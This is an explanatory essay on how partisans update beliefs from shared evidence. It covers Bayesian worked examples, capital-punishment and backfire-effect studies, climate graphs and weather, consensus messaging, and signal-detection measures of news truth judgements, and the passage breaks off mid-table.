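# Partisan bias in updating beliefs from shared evidence: climate trends and the truth of news

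## What it means to update on the same evidence

A Democrat and a Republican who look at the same graph of global temperature often come away with different beliefs about how the climate will change. Political scientists and psychologists have studied such disagreements since the 1940s, mostly in the United States. Many of them blame partisan bias, a tendency to accept information that favours one's own side more readily than equally good information that does not. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) quotes an influential statement of this idea from 1960, that identifying with a party "raises a perceptual screen". But the two people also held different beliefs before they saw the graph, and people who start with different beliefs usually still disagree after seeing the same evidence. How much of the disagreement comes from partisan bias, and how much from prior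 beliefs? Does it help if people can see one another's answers?

### Gap, movement, direction and accuracy

Studies of the subject measure four things, and writers often report a finding about one as a finding about another. The partisan gap is the difference between two political groups' average answers, whatever its cause, and one survey is enough to measure it. Movement is how much people change their beliefs after they see the evidence. Measuring it requires asking people before and after, or comparing people who saw the evidence with similar people who did not. Movement also has a direction, towards what the evidence supports or away from it, and researchers call movement away from it backlash or a backfire effect. Accuracy is how close a belief is to the truth.

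These come apart easily. Two groups can move by the same amount in the same direction and leave the gap as wide as it was. People can also follow the evidence and end up further from the truth, if the evidence is bad. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe an experiment in which a climate conspiracy video made liberals and conservatives alike less likely to believe that scientists agree on human-caused warming. Both groups took the information in, and that was the trouble. (With headlines, accuracy itself needs splitting, since skill at telling true from false differs from a general readiness to call things true.)

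### Two readers and Bayes' rule

The usual yardstick for how far a belief ought to move is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, as a person judges them before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on the claim.

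For example, the Democrat might give a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, to the claim that the coming decade will be warmer than the last one, and the Republican 0.30, or odds of about 0.43 to 1. Both think the graph is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so both double their odds. The Democrat's odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89, and the Republican's to about 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46. The Republican's probability rises more, by 16 percentage points against 9, but the Republican still thinks the claim is more likely false than true. Because neither probability crosses 0.5, a survey that asked only for a yes or a no would record no change.

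The gap in this example shrinks from 50 points to 43, but whether it shrinks depends on the two people's priors. With priors of 0.50 and 0.10, the same ratio gives posteriors of 0.67 and 0.18, and the gap grows from 40 points to 48. Two people can therefore give the evidence exactly the same weight and still end up further apart in percentage points.

Now suppose they disagree about the source. The Democrat thinks it is right two times in three, which again gives a ratio of 2. The Republican thinks it is right only two times in five, so it would publish such a graph with probability 0.4 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false, a ratio of 2/3. The Republican's belief falls from 0.30 to 0.22 while the Democrat's rises to 0.89, so the gap is now 67 points even though both have followed the rule. A ratio below 1 takes more than ordinary distrust, since a source that one merely ignores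 has a ratio of 1. It can still be reasonable. Druckman and McGrath give the case of a listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but opposed to the listener's interests, and who sensibly does the opposite of what the speaker advises.

People's beliefs can diverge in response to the same evidence even when they trust the source equally. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, discuss a study in which people read about a false alarm that put American nuclear forces on heightened alert for three minutes before officials caught the mistake. Supporters of nuclear deterrence became more convinced that it was safe, and opponents became more convinced that it was not. The article they read gives reasonable support to either conclusion, depending on whether one thinks a safe system needs a reliable alarm or reliable checks on the alarm. Benoît and Dubra argue that most of these people already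 knew of the incident, and that those who trusted checks had been reassured by it, which is partly why they supported deterrence. If this is right, new evidence should split the population when it is ambiguous and resembles what people have already seen, but should not split it systematically when it is of an unfamiliar kind.

Many of the answers people give about graphs are quantities, such as a forecast for a later year. For these Gerber and Green use another version of the rule, which treats both the belief and the evidence as normally distributed:

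new estimate = old estimate + (evidence − old estimate) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

Here σ₀² is the person's uncertainty about the old estimate and σ₁² is their uncertainty about the evidence. Suppose two readers expect warming of 0.3 and 0.1 degrees, and the evidence points to 0.4. If each thinks the evidence is as uncertain as their own guess, they move halfway toward it, to 0.35 and 0.25. If the second reader instead thinks the evidence is nine times as uncertain, that reader moves only a tenth of the way, to 0.13, and the gap between the two grows from 0.2 to 0.22. In this version of the model, doubting the evidence makes people move less toward it but never away from it, so a real backfire effect would be a more striking finding than a persistent gap.

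Disagreement after shared evidence does not by itself show bias, and neither does a widening gap. Gerber and Green propose a stricter test of whether partisans who are equally uncertain beforehand, and who consider the source equally credible in advance, respond equally to what it reports. Kahan adds in *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* that people may ignore an argument in an experiment because they have already encountered it and taken it into account. Bayes' rule also doesn't specify how to determine a likelihood ratio, so someone who bases it on how well the evidence fits their existing beliefs can apply the rule correctly every time and never learn anything.

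### Where bias can enter

Bias can begin with what people attend to. Gerber and Green model a partisan who shrinks each piece of bad news about their party by a constant factor, so a scandal of size 10 might register as a 6. The same formula covers someone who avoids the bad news, although the studies Gerber and Green reviewed gave little support to the idea that people choose political information by its expected content. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, count selective memory as another route to bias.

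People may also rate the same evidence differently. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) found that participants in experiments on affirmative action and gun control judged arguments for their own side to be stronger, accepted them uncritically and argued against the rest. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, looked harder for refutations and judged those arguments weaker. It can be reasonable to check a surprising claim more carefully, but this biases the result when people don't check agreeable claims with the same care.

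The last element is how much people revise their beliefs, which need not match how they rate the evidence. A voter can call an argument dishonest and still change their view slightly because of it. Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, attributes much of the confusion in the field to the word "reject", which writers use both for disliking evidence and for being unmoved by it.

### The capital punishment experiment

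That ambiguity affects the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the protocol. Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half of them for capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates across states and the other compared them over time. The researchers varied which method went with which finding and which finding came first.

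For each study, students first read a card with only the result and reported, on a scale from −8 to 8, how it had changed their views. They then read a description of the method and criticisms of it, rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, and wrote a short essay. Finally, they again reported any change in their views.

| Average answer, −8 to 8 | Supporters | Opponents |
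|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support after the bare result: deterrence | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Reported change in support after the bare result: no deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Reported change in support after details and criticisms: deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Reported change in support after details and criticisms: no deterrence | 0.7 | −0.8 |

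Each group rated the study that agreed with it more highly, which Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. They also concluded that mixed evidence drives people's views further apart. Across both studies, supporters reported shifting 1.5 points in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points against it. But both groups reported moving toward each study's finding when they had seen only its results. The groups diverged only after reading about the methods and criticisms, which fits the idea that people argue against evidence they dislike.

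The evidence for polarization has two weaknesses. First, the students reported their own change, and a committed person who has just written an essay may well say they are "more convinced than ever" when their attitude hasn't changed. Second, according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that calculated the difference between attitudes measured before and after has found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find it again on capital punishment, but they also relied on people's reports of their own change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, are a little less categorical and say that genuine polarization does occur after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

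The other weakness is that every student read both studies. Without a comparison group, we cannot know how reading either study alone would have affected the students' answers, or what they would have answered after reading nothing of substance.

### Later tests of backfire

Guess and Coppock supplied the missing comparison. They recruited 686 people online (the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*) and, using updated versions of the 1979 materials, randomly assigned them to read two reports that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, two inconclusive ones or some mixture. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, people who read two supporting reports scored about one point higher than those who read two contrary ones, among supporters and opponents of the death penalty alike. Support for the penalty also moved in the direction of the evidence, but less,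 by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. The opponents' answers averaged below 2 on a scale that starts at 1, so they had little room to fall.

The 118 people who drew one report of each kind in effect repeated the original experiment, and Guess and Coppock found the same pattern when they analysed the answers in the original way. Supporters and opponents each preferred the report that agreed with their view, and they reported shifts of 2.6 and −3.1 points respectively. The 1979 result therefore replicates, but the inference from it fails, because the randomized comparison in the same study shows people moving towards the evidence. The biased ratings are real, and *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a paper on how the public judges scientific experts, treats them as well established.

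Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments on other issues. In one, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people saw invented findings on gun laws within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, and hardly changed their views. The clearest effect was among supporters of stricter laws, whose support fell by seven or eight percentage points when the findings contradicted their position. In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched pairs of videos about the minimum wage. Compared with a mixed pair, two videos in favour of an increase raised the wage that Democrats preferred by $1.51 and the wage that Republicans preferred by $0.80, while two videos against it lowered them by $1.38 and $1.05 respectively. Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates for supporters and opponents showed views moving in the direction of the information.

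The term "backfire effect" comes from a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016, revised 2018) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. Poynter (2016) reported that in an earlier version with 36 issues, only the Iraq item had backfired. According to the psychology blog Mind Hacks, in *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections moved beliefs significantly towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

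Updating in the same direction does not close the partisan gap. Coppock describes an experiment in which some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. Both Democrats and Republicans became more supportive of the tax, by between half a point and a full point on a seven-point scale. They had started more than a point apart and stayed about that far apart. Effects of this kind are usually small, around five percentage points, and between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days.

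An average can also hide a few people who move away from the evidence if most move towards it, and Guess and Coppock say they cannot rule such people out. Their participants read what the experimenters gave them, in calm conditions, whereas at home they could have avoided it. I would not rely on these experiments to predict how people behave during a heated argument.

People can update in the right direction but by a biased amount. If the Republican in the worked example treats a graph that deserves a ratio of 2 as if it deserved 1.2, that person's belief rises from 0.30 to 0.34 when it should have reached 0.46. A test for backlash would not detect this shortfall, because the belief still rose. The shortfall could come from a wish to protect the party's position or from an honest judgement that the source is weak, and only experiments that separate motive from prior belief can distinguish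 the two.

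## How partisans read climate graphs and the weather

Researchers have often used the record of Arctic sea ice to study how partisans read evidence. Satellites have measured the ice since 1979, and it reaches its yearly minimum in September. According to the US National Snow and Ice Data Center, that minimum has declined by 12.1% per decade, relative to the average for 1981 to 2010. The September area fell to a record low in 2012, almost three million square kilometres below the levels of the 1980s, but it was somewhat larger in 2013, so a graph that stops in 2013 shows a long fall with an upturn at the end.

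### The last point on the graph

Endpoint bias is the tendency to judge a trend by the last point on a graph instead of the whole series. Giving the last point extra weight would make sense if each year's ice drifted up or down at random from the year before, because the latest figure would be the best forecast and the earlier ones would add nothing. But Arctic sea ice behaves much more like a steady trend with weather noise around it. In that kind of series, the 2013 figure is only one observation among 35, and some recovery is likely after a record low even when the trend has not changed. Researchers quoted in Inverse's *Misinterpretation of Climate Data Comes Down to Political Loyalty* attribute misreadings of a NASA graph to its rising last point, and they used that graph in an experiment on peer networks.

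News coverage made the upturn look bigger. In 2013, FoxNews.com ran the headline "Arctic sea ice up 60 percent in 2013" above satellite images from 2012 and 2013. A percentage rise from a record low can sound like a full recovery when it isn't. For example, a quantity that falls from 100 to 50 and then grows by 60% reaches only 80.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Overcoming the Effects of Selective Presentation of Scientific Information in Partisan Media* (2014) describes an experiment in which Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Bruce Hardy used this story. They focused on the 465 conservatives in an online sample of 958. They randomly assigned 174 of these conservatives to see the images, the headline and a caption about a "whopping" increase, 148 to see the same story followed by a corrective presentation, and 143 to read about baseball. Everyone then answered questions about the extent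 of the ice and forecast its trend.

The corrective presentation began with information about NASA, the source of the data, which conservatives had little reason to distrust. An animated graph then plotted the ice year by year from 1979 to 2013, with a trend line on top, so that viewers could draw the conclusion themselves. The presentation also included a NASA scientist's analogy to a student who gets a C, a D, an F and then a D. The student has improved since the last exam, but nobody should expect an A on the final. Jamieson and Hardy call the method LIVA, for leveraging (a source's credibility), involving, visualizing and analogizing.

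Conservatives who saw only the Fox story were more likely to deny that the ice was trending downward. Those who also saw the presentation knew more about the extent of the ice than those who saw only the Fox story or those who read about baseball. The presentation had a weaker effect on forecasts, where it only blunted the effect of the Fox story. Jamieson and Hardy think the presentation worked because it did not attack the story and so did not provoke people into defending their side. They may be right, but the experiment cannot test this because no group saw a direct rebuttal. It also cannot separate the effects of the analogy or NASA's reputation from the effect of seeing all the data. *Leveraging scientific credibility about Arctic sea ice trends*, which reports the experiment, describes it as a pilot in its abstract.

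The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Overcoming end-point bias* (2016) summarises a follow-up in which Hardy and Jamieson found that the Fox story also made liberals and moderates less likely to answer correctly about the ice and less likely to predict a decline. The effect was larger than among conservatives, even though liberals are more inclined to distrust Fox News. Adding the animated graph and the analogy again countered the effect.

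Hardy and Jamieson attribute the larger effect on liberals and moderates to their having more room to raise their forecasts, because conservatives already tended to forecast more ice. Suppose a headline misleads a third of the people who would otherwise have answered correctly. Accuracy would fall by 30 percentage points in a group where 90% would have been right, but by only 20 in a group where 60% would have been right, even though the two groups are equally gullible. The larger effect on liberals is therefore weak evidence that they weigh such stories differently, and it does not show that they are more biased.

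Other misleading material has produced different patterns. The conspiracy video that Druckman and McGrath describe influenced both liberals and conservatives. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, McCright and colleagues found that articles giving climate sceptics equal space affected conservatives most and liberals not at all. Liberals may find it easier to recognise and dismiss an article that disputes the whole of climate science than a true but unrepresentative number about ice.

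Outside the laboratory, the 2013 upturn in Arctic sea ice seems to have changed little. In the abstract of *Does Reality Matter*, which covers surveys about the Arctic, Hamilton (2015) reports that more than two-thirds of respondents knew that the ice had declined over several decades. That share differed sharply by ideology and did not appear to shift after the low of 2012 or the higher figure of 2013. In an earlier survey, from 2011, Hamilton found that 80% of people who accepted human-caused climate change answered the sea-ice question correctly, against 32% of those who thought the climate was not changing. He suspects that many respondents did not know about the ice and inferred an answer from their general view of the climate. If so, the 48-point difference reflects how far apart the two groups started, and we can infer very little from it about how either would treat new data.

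### Noticing the weather and explaining it

People also experience climate trends directly through the weather, without an editor choosing where the data end. Partisans can disagree about what happened, such as whether floods have become more common, or agree about that and disagree about the cause. Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026) review studies of both kinds of disagreement in *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*.

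Beliefs affect what people think has happened. Zappalà found in 2023 that rural households in Bangladesh who believed droughts were becoming more frequent tended to overestimate how many there had been. A 2020 study by Shao and colleagues compared the expectations of people on the American Gulf Coast with scientific projections of sea-level rise. With actual vulnerability held constant, Republicans were much more confident than Democrats that rising seas would not threaten them. The Bangladeshi study is better evidence about perception because it concerns past events that can be checked. However, its households were not American partisans, and a prior belief can distort a vague memory without any wish to defend a party. Someone who can't remember whether there were three droughts or four may reasonably rely on what they believe about how common droughts are.

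In other places partisans agree about the event and disagree only about its cause. Bayes and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in Pittsburgh in which Democrats and other residents saw similar changes in flood risk, but Democrats attributed the flooding more strongly to climate change. A 2018 study of several extreme weather events by Zanocco and colleagues also found that liberals and conservatives perceived similar harm, but liberals were significantly more likely to connect the severity of the event with climate change. People can see a flooded basement for themselves, but they have to rely on scientists, journalists or politicians to connect it to the global climate, and the two sides already differ in whom they believe.

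Trust in warnings can also affect behaviour. Long and colleagues combined smartphone location data with the 2016 election results in Florida and found that residents of Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow an evacuation advisory for a hurricane in 2017. There was no such gap for earlier hurricanes. A lasting difference in how Republicans and Democrats perceive storms would have appeared then too, so a change in how people regarded the warnings is a better explanation. However, the data are for precincts, so they don't identify which residents stayed.

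Researchers testing whether a warming climate changes people's opinions need a measure of warming that does not depend on what people remember. Binelli, Loveless and Schaffner (2023), in *Explaining Perceptions of Climate Change in the US*, used one that Kaufmann and colleagues had built from weather-station records. For each county, it counts the days of the year for which the highest temperature of the past 30 years is more recent than the lowest. In a stable climate, the count would be about 182, or half the year. A count above 182 means that the county has warmed, and a count above 201 means that it has warmed strongly.

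Binelli and colleagues matched this index to the answers of about 9,400 Americans in a 2014 survey, which offered five positions on climate change, from "not a real issue" to a serious problem that needs immediate action. People in counties that had warmed more were more likely to take the problem seriously, but party and ideology had about twice the impact. Conservatives in warming counties were, if anything, less ready to acknowledge climate change, but the study found no corresponding difference by party.

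There is reason for some caution about the twofold ratio. The full model gives every county its own term, and in a survey from a single year those terms should absorb all differences between counties, including how much each has warmed, so it is unclear what information is left for estimating the effect of warming. The estimated coefficient is also about twenty times as large in the full model as in a simple one that contains only the climate measures. And the survey asked for people's opinions on climate change, not whether they had noticed local warming, so it couldn't distinguish someone who noticed the heat and blamed natural cycles from someone who noticed nothing.

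Recent weather appears to affect beliefs about climate change more than older weather does, which resembles endpoint bias. Binelli and colleagues recount that Kaufmann's group found beliefs were especially strongly related to recent record temperatures, and scepticism was greater in counties that had recently cooled. Attention to climate change also fades quickly after unusual weather. Bayes and colleagues describe an analysis of Twitter posts about 18 major hurricanes, which found that discussion of climate change rose by 80% in the affected regions and soon fell back. Across 46 countries, unusual temperatures slightly increased internet searches about climate change for a few days. In the United States, attention also rises after extreme weather, but it remains lower in Republican areas than in Democratic ones.

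The clearest case of experience narrowing the partisan gap comes from a hurricane in North Carolina. Usry, Husser and Sparks reported in 2022 that Republicans directly affected by the storm moved closer to Democrats, on average, in how threatening they considered climate change. Yet the most politically engaged and strongly partisan Republicans became more sceptical. The averages in the previous section could have hidden people who moved away from the evidence, as some apparently did here. But the study covers one storm in one state, and a result for a subgroup is more likely to arise by chance than a result for everyone. Bayes and colleagues do not treat it as typical. Across the studies they review, extreme weather mostly leaves polarization roughly unchanged, and they call for more research that follows the same people over time.

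People's reports of their own losses predict their views better than the losses themselves. In a 2019 study of ten American communities, Zanocco and colleagues found that people who reported more personal harm from extreme weather gave more support to policies for limiting climate change, even among conservatives. Distance from the event and the damage people had suffered made no difference. A meta-analysis by Xia and colleagues found the same contrast between self-reports and actual weather. People who already worry about the climate may be more likely to say a storm harmed them, so these findings don't show that feeling harmed changes minds.

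### Good news and bad news about warming

Everyone experiences the weather slightly differently, but in an experiment researchers can give two groups an identical report and measure how far each group's beliefs move. Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2016) did this with forecasts of global temperature in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, and the lecture slides in Sunstein (2018), *How do People Really Think about Climate Change*, give the details. The researchers recruited 302 Americans online and sorted them into strong, moderate and weak believers in man-made climate change by asking whether it was happening, whether they supported the Paris agreement and whether they considered themselves environmentalists. The sorting did not use party, and not all the weak believers were sceptics.

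Participants first read that many scientists expected warming of up to 6 degrees Fahrenheit, and gave their own estimate. They then had to imagine that prominent scientists had reassessed the evidence. A random half got good news, with likely warming of only 1 to 5 degrees, and the rest got bad news, with 7 to 11 degrees. Everyone then estimated again. Because the 6-degree figure might have influenced people's first answers, the researchers also ran a version without it.

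| Belief in man-made climate change | First estimate (°F) | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with the 6-degree figure | 6.3 | −0.9 | nearly +2 |
| Moderate, with the figure | 5.9 | about −1.5 | about +1.5 |
| Weak, with the figure | 3.6 | about −1 | about 0 |
| Strong, without the figure | 5.3 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Moderate, without the figure | 5.6 | −1.6 | +1.8 |
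| Weak, without the figure | 4.2 | −1.85 | +1.4 |

Strong believers changed their estimates more after bad news, and weak believers changed theirs more after good news. Sunstein's explanation is that people want to be proved right. A report of worse warming is unpleasant for everyone, but it vindicates people who have worried for years, while good news suggests their worry was misplaced. No group's average moved away from the evidence. Still, in the version with the 6-degree figure, the gap between strong and weak believers grew from 2.7 degrees to about 4.6 after bad news, though it hardly changed after good news.

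People's starting estimates could explain part of this pattern. The good news centred on 3 degrees and the bad news on 9, so the same report surprised some groups more than others. Without the 6-degree figure, strong believers started 2.3 degrees from the centre of the good news and 3.7 from the centre of the bad. They moved about three-fifths of the way in both cases, which shows no asymmetry. With the figure, they moved about a quarter of the way towards the good news and about 70% of the way towards the bad, so they gave the bad news more weight. Sunstein says that the analysis accounted for people's first estimates, and group averages allow only a rough check. But the averages suggest that the asymmetry among strong believers is less robust than it looks.

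The weak believers are harder to explain this way. In both versions, their average fell below 3 degrees after good news, past the middle of the scientists' new range. Under the previous section's rule for normally distributed beliefs, a person can move towards the evidence but never past it. Perhaps some of them took the low end of the range, 1 degree, as the real message. They would then have read agreeable news as better than it was, which would be the closest these results come to showing partisan bias.

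Sunstein also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on motives. A person who names 6 degrees may think 7 much more or much less likely than 5. Someone who already gave high figures a fair chance will move more easily toward a new high figure. The researchers recorded only one number from each person, so they could not tell how likely each person thought other figures were. Skewed priors could in theory produce the two groups' opposite asymmetries. Sunstein's claim that a stream of mixed climate news will push people's beliefs further apart goes beyond the experiment, since each participant received only one report.

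Researchers have found little evidence for the related idea that people are biased toward good news. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, gave more than 1,500 people news about matters like cancer survival and infant mortality. They did not overtrust the good news, and the estimate was precise. Kube, Wullenkord and colleagues (2023), in *How people update their beliefs about climate change*, tested the idea on climate change in two experiments with 278 and 306 people. Participants estimated the probability of events such as floods and water shortages, saw a scientific forecast and estimated again. A forecast counted as good news if it was lower than their first estimate and bad news if it was higher. People did not give more weight to the good news in either experiment.

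Kube and colleagues criticise Sunstein's team for relying on a single question and invented information. Their own first experiment used 16 scenarios based on real forecasts. Their result counts against a general preference for pleasant climate news, but it doesn't rule out a preference for being vindicated, because the opposite preferences of strong and weak believers could cancel out in the average. Kube and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Vlasceanu and colleagues, in which people of different ideologies corrected their political beliefs in proportion to how wrong those beliefs had been.

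### What scientific agreement tells people

Many campaigns tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, because many people underestimate this agreement. In an American survey reported in *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), respondents put agreement at 78% on average, and only 12% put it at 95% or more.

Telling people about the scientific consensus changes their estimate of it more than their belief in climate change. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), an experiment with 10,527 people, the message reduced misperceptions of the consensus by nearly half a standard deviation but raised belief in climate change only slightly. In a 2018 study that Bayes and colleagues cite, 72% of strong Republicans knew that scientists believed humans were changing the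 climate, but only 36% believed it themselves. Many strong Republicans evidently accepted that scientists held this view without treating it as good evidence about the climate.

They may have had a reason, since scientists would be nearly unanimous if they were competent and the evidence was clear, but also if they were all biased in the same direction. Suppose that if scientists are impartial, the probability that almost all of them endorse human-caused warming is 0.9 if it is real and 0.05 if it is not. If they are biased, the probability is 0.9 either way. One listener gives a probability of 0.8 both to warming and to the scientists' impartiality, and another gives 0.3 to both. For the trusting listener, the consensus has a likelihood ratio of about 4.1, and belief in warming rises from 0.80 to 0.94. For the suspicious listener, the ratio is only 1.4, and belief rises from 0.30 to 0.37.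 The suspicious listener's estimate that the scientists are impartial also drops from 0.30 to 0.13, while the trusting listener's falls only from 0.80 to 0.76.

*Rebuilding GeoHealth* cites a January 2026 Pew survey in which 89% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were confident that scientists act in the public interest. To measure how people revise their views of the climate and of scientists together, Orchinik and colleagues asked 847 Americans to imagine five levels of agreement among climate scientists, from 50% to 99%. At each level, people rated how likely human-caused climate change was, and how skilled and how biased scientists on each side of the question were likely to be.

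Each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on average, so going from 50% to 97% would add about 11 points. Each point of agreement also raised people's ratings of how skilled the scientists who supported the consensus were by 0.15 points, and of how biased they were by 0.11. Democrats believed more in climate change to begin with, but Orchinik and colleagues did not detect a difference in how strongly Democrats and Republicans responded.

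Changes in how people saw the scientists accounted for 45% of the effect on climate belief in this group, and for 40% and 9% in two further samples. The scientists' perceived skill mattered most. These estimates rest on correlations between answers that the same people gave one after another, and people who saw five rising percentages in a row could guess which answers were expected. The estimates also vary widely, which is another reason not to rely on any one of them.

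About a quarter of participants, though, believed less in climate change as agreement among scientists rose. When agreement went from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief. Some may find near-unanimity suspicious, but the step was so small that many of the drops could come from careless answers on a 100-point scale. Changes in how people rated the scientists predicted these differences better than demographic variables, including party, though neither predicted them well. To test the role of credibility more directly, the researchers gave another 837 people a paragraph on the long history of climate science, which raised belief by a further 2.4 points (plausible range 0.4 to 4.4).

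Experiments on Republicans alone have sometimes backfired. Bayes and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Zhou that tested eight messages in which former members of Congress urged the government to do more about climate change. None of the messages increased Republicans' support for government action, and three reduced it. Unlike consensus messages, which report a fact, these messages asked people to support a policy. Bayes and colleagues say backlash is uncommon in this field. Some researchers have found that Republicans who doubt climate change feel manipulated by consensus messages, but others have not.

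The broadest comparison so far supports the view that such messages work a little on both sides. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) describes a 2026 study in which Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested the ten most-cited strategies for talking about climate change. Several messages changed the attitudes of both Democrats and Republicans. Messages about scientific consensus did the most to convince people that the world had warmed over the past century, but they moved beliefs by only a few percentage points. None of the messages made people more likely to say they would donate to environmental organisations.

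## How partisans judge whether news is true

A news headline is already true or false when someone reads it, whereas nobody can check a forecast of warming for years. Researchers can therefore show Democrats and Republicans the same headlines and count each side's mistakes. But the count alone doesn't explain much, because someone who believes a false story may be bad at telling true stories from false ones, may believe nearly everything, or may believe nearly everything that flatters their party. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out that two people can get the same number of answers right even though one believes everything and the other believes nothing.

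### Skill and threshold

Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for example how well people can tell a faint tone from background noise. Applied to news, it treats a true headline as the signal. Calling a true headline true is a hit, and calling a false headline true is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of true headlines that a person calls true, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of false headlines that the person calls true. (The other two outcomes, misses and correct rejections, add no information, because their rates are 1 − H and 1 − FA.)

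The theory assumes that each headline seems more or less plausible to the reader. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reader picks a point on this scale of plausibility and calls everything above it true. Two numbers then describe the reader:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. The index d′ measures truth sensitivity, which is the distance between the average plausibility of true headlines and that of false ones. A reader who cannot tell them apart has a d′ of 0. The index c measures the acceptance threshold, which is how plausible a headline must seem before the reader calls it true. A threshold of 0 is midway between the two averages. Readers with a negative threshold accept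 headlines easily, and those with a positive threshold are hard to convince.

Consider a partisan who judges some headlines that suit their party and some that do not:

| | Congenial news | Uncongenial news |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate, FA | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| z(H) | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| z(FA) | −0.25 | −1.04 |
| Truth sensitivity, d′ | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Acceptance threshold, c | −0.39 | 0.39 |
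| Simple score, H − FA | 0.45 | 0.45 |

This person tells true from false equally well in both kinds of news, but accepts congenial headlines much more readily. The difference between the two thresholds, 0.78, measures the partisan bias. The simple score H − FA does not reflect this bias, because the bias raises both rates for congenial news by 25 percentage points and the subtraction cancels the increase. The share of correct answers does not reflect it either. If half the headlines are true, the person gets 72.5% right in both columns.

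The simple score can also differ between people who are equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. Someone with the same d′ of 1.29 but a very strict threshold of 1.2 would accept 29% of true headlines and 3% of false ones, giving a simple score of only 0.26.

Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both judge news in this way and see the same headline, one that favours Democrats. If it is true, the Democrat accepts it with probability 0.85 and the Republican with probability 0.60. If it is false, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.15. The partisan gap is 25 points either way. If both readers moved their thresholds to 0, the gap would vanish, but their accuracy would rise only from 72.5% to 74%. In this example, bias therefore causes the whole gap but very few of the mistakes. If the readers instead kept their original thresholds and doubled their truth sensitivity, their accuracy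 would rise to about 88% and the gap would shrink to 14 points.

A lower threshold for congenial news does not have to come from wishful thinking. Under Bayes' rule, a reader who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should call a headline true whenever they think it more likely true than false. Given the assumptions of signal detection theory, the best threshold is then

c = −ln(prior odds) / d′

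where ln is the natural logarithm and the prior odds are the odds the reader gives to headlines of that kind being true. The reader in the table would be following this rule exactly if they expected 62% of congenial headlines and 38% of uncongenial ones to be true. With a lower d′, smaller differences in expectation are enough, because someone who learns little from reading a headline should rely more on what they expected. The difference in c therefore describes a pattern of answers and leaves its cause open. To find the cause, researchers need other designs, such as assigning people to teams at random.

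### Thresholds move more than skill

The most detailed measurements of both indices come from Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*. They ran four experiments with 2,423 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant saw 60 real headlines, 15 for each combination of true or false and pro-Democratic or pro-Republican. Some participants judged whether each headline was true, and others said whether they would consider sharing the story online.

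Gawronski and colleagues showed the headlines without their sources to test how well people judge the claims themselves. In most earlier studies, the false headlines carried the name of a dubious website and the true ones the name of a mainstream outlet, so participants could do well just by recognising the outlet.

In the fourth experiment, 569 people answered the question about sharing, and about half of them first judged whether each headline was true. The averages were:

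| Question | d′, congenial | d′, uncongenial | c, congenial | c, uncongenial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.23 | 0.57 |
| Would you share it? (not asked about truth first) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.18 |
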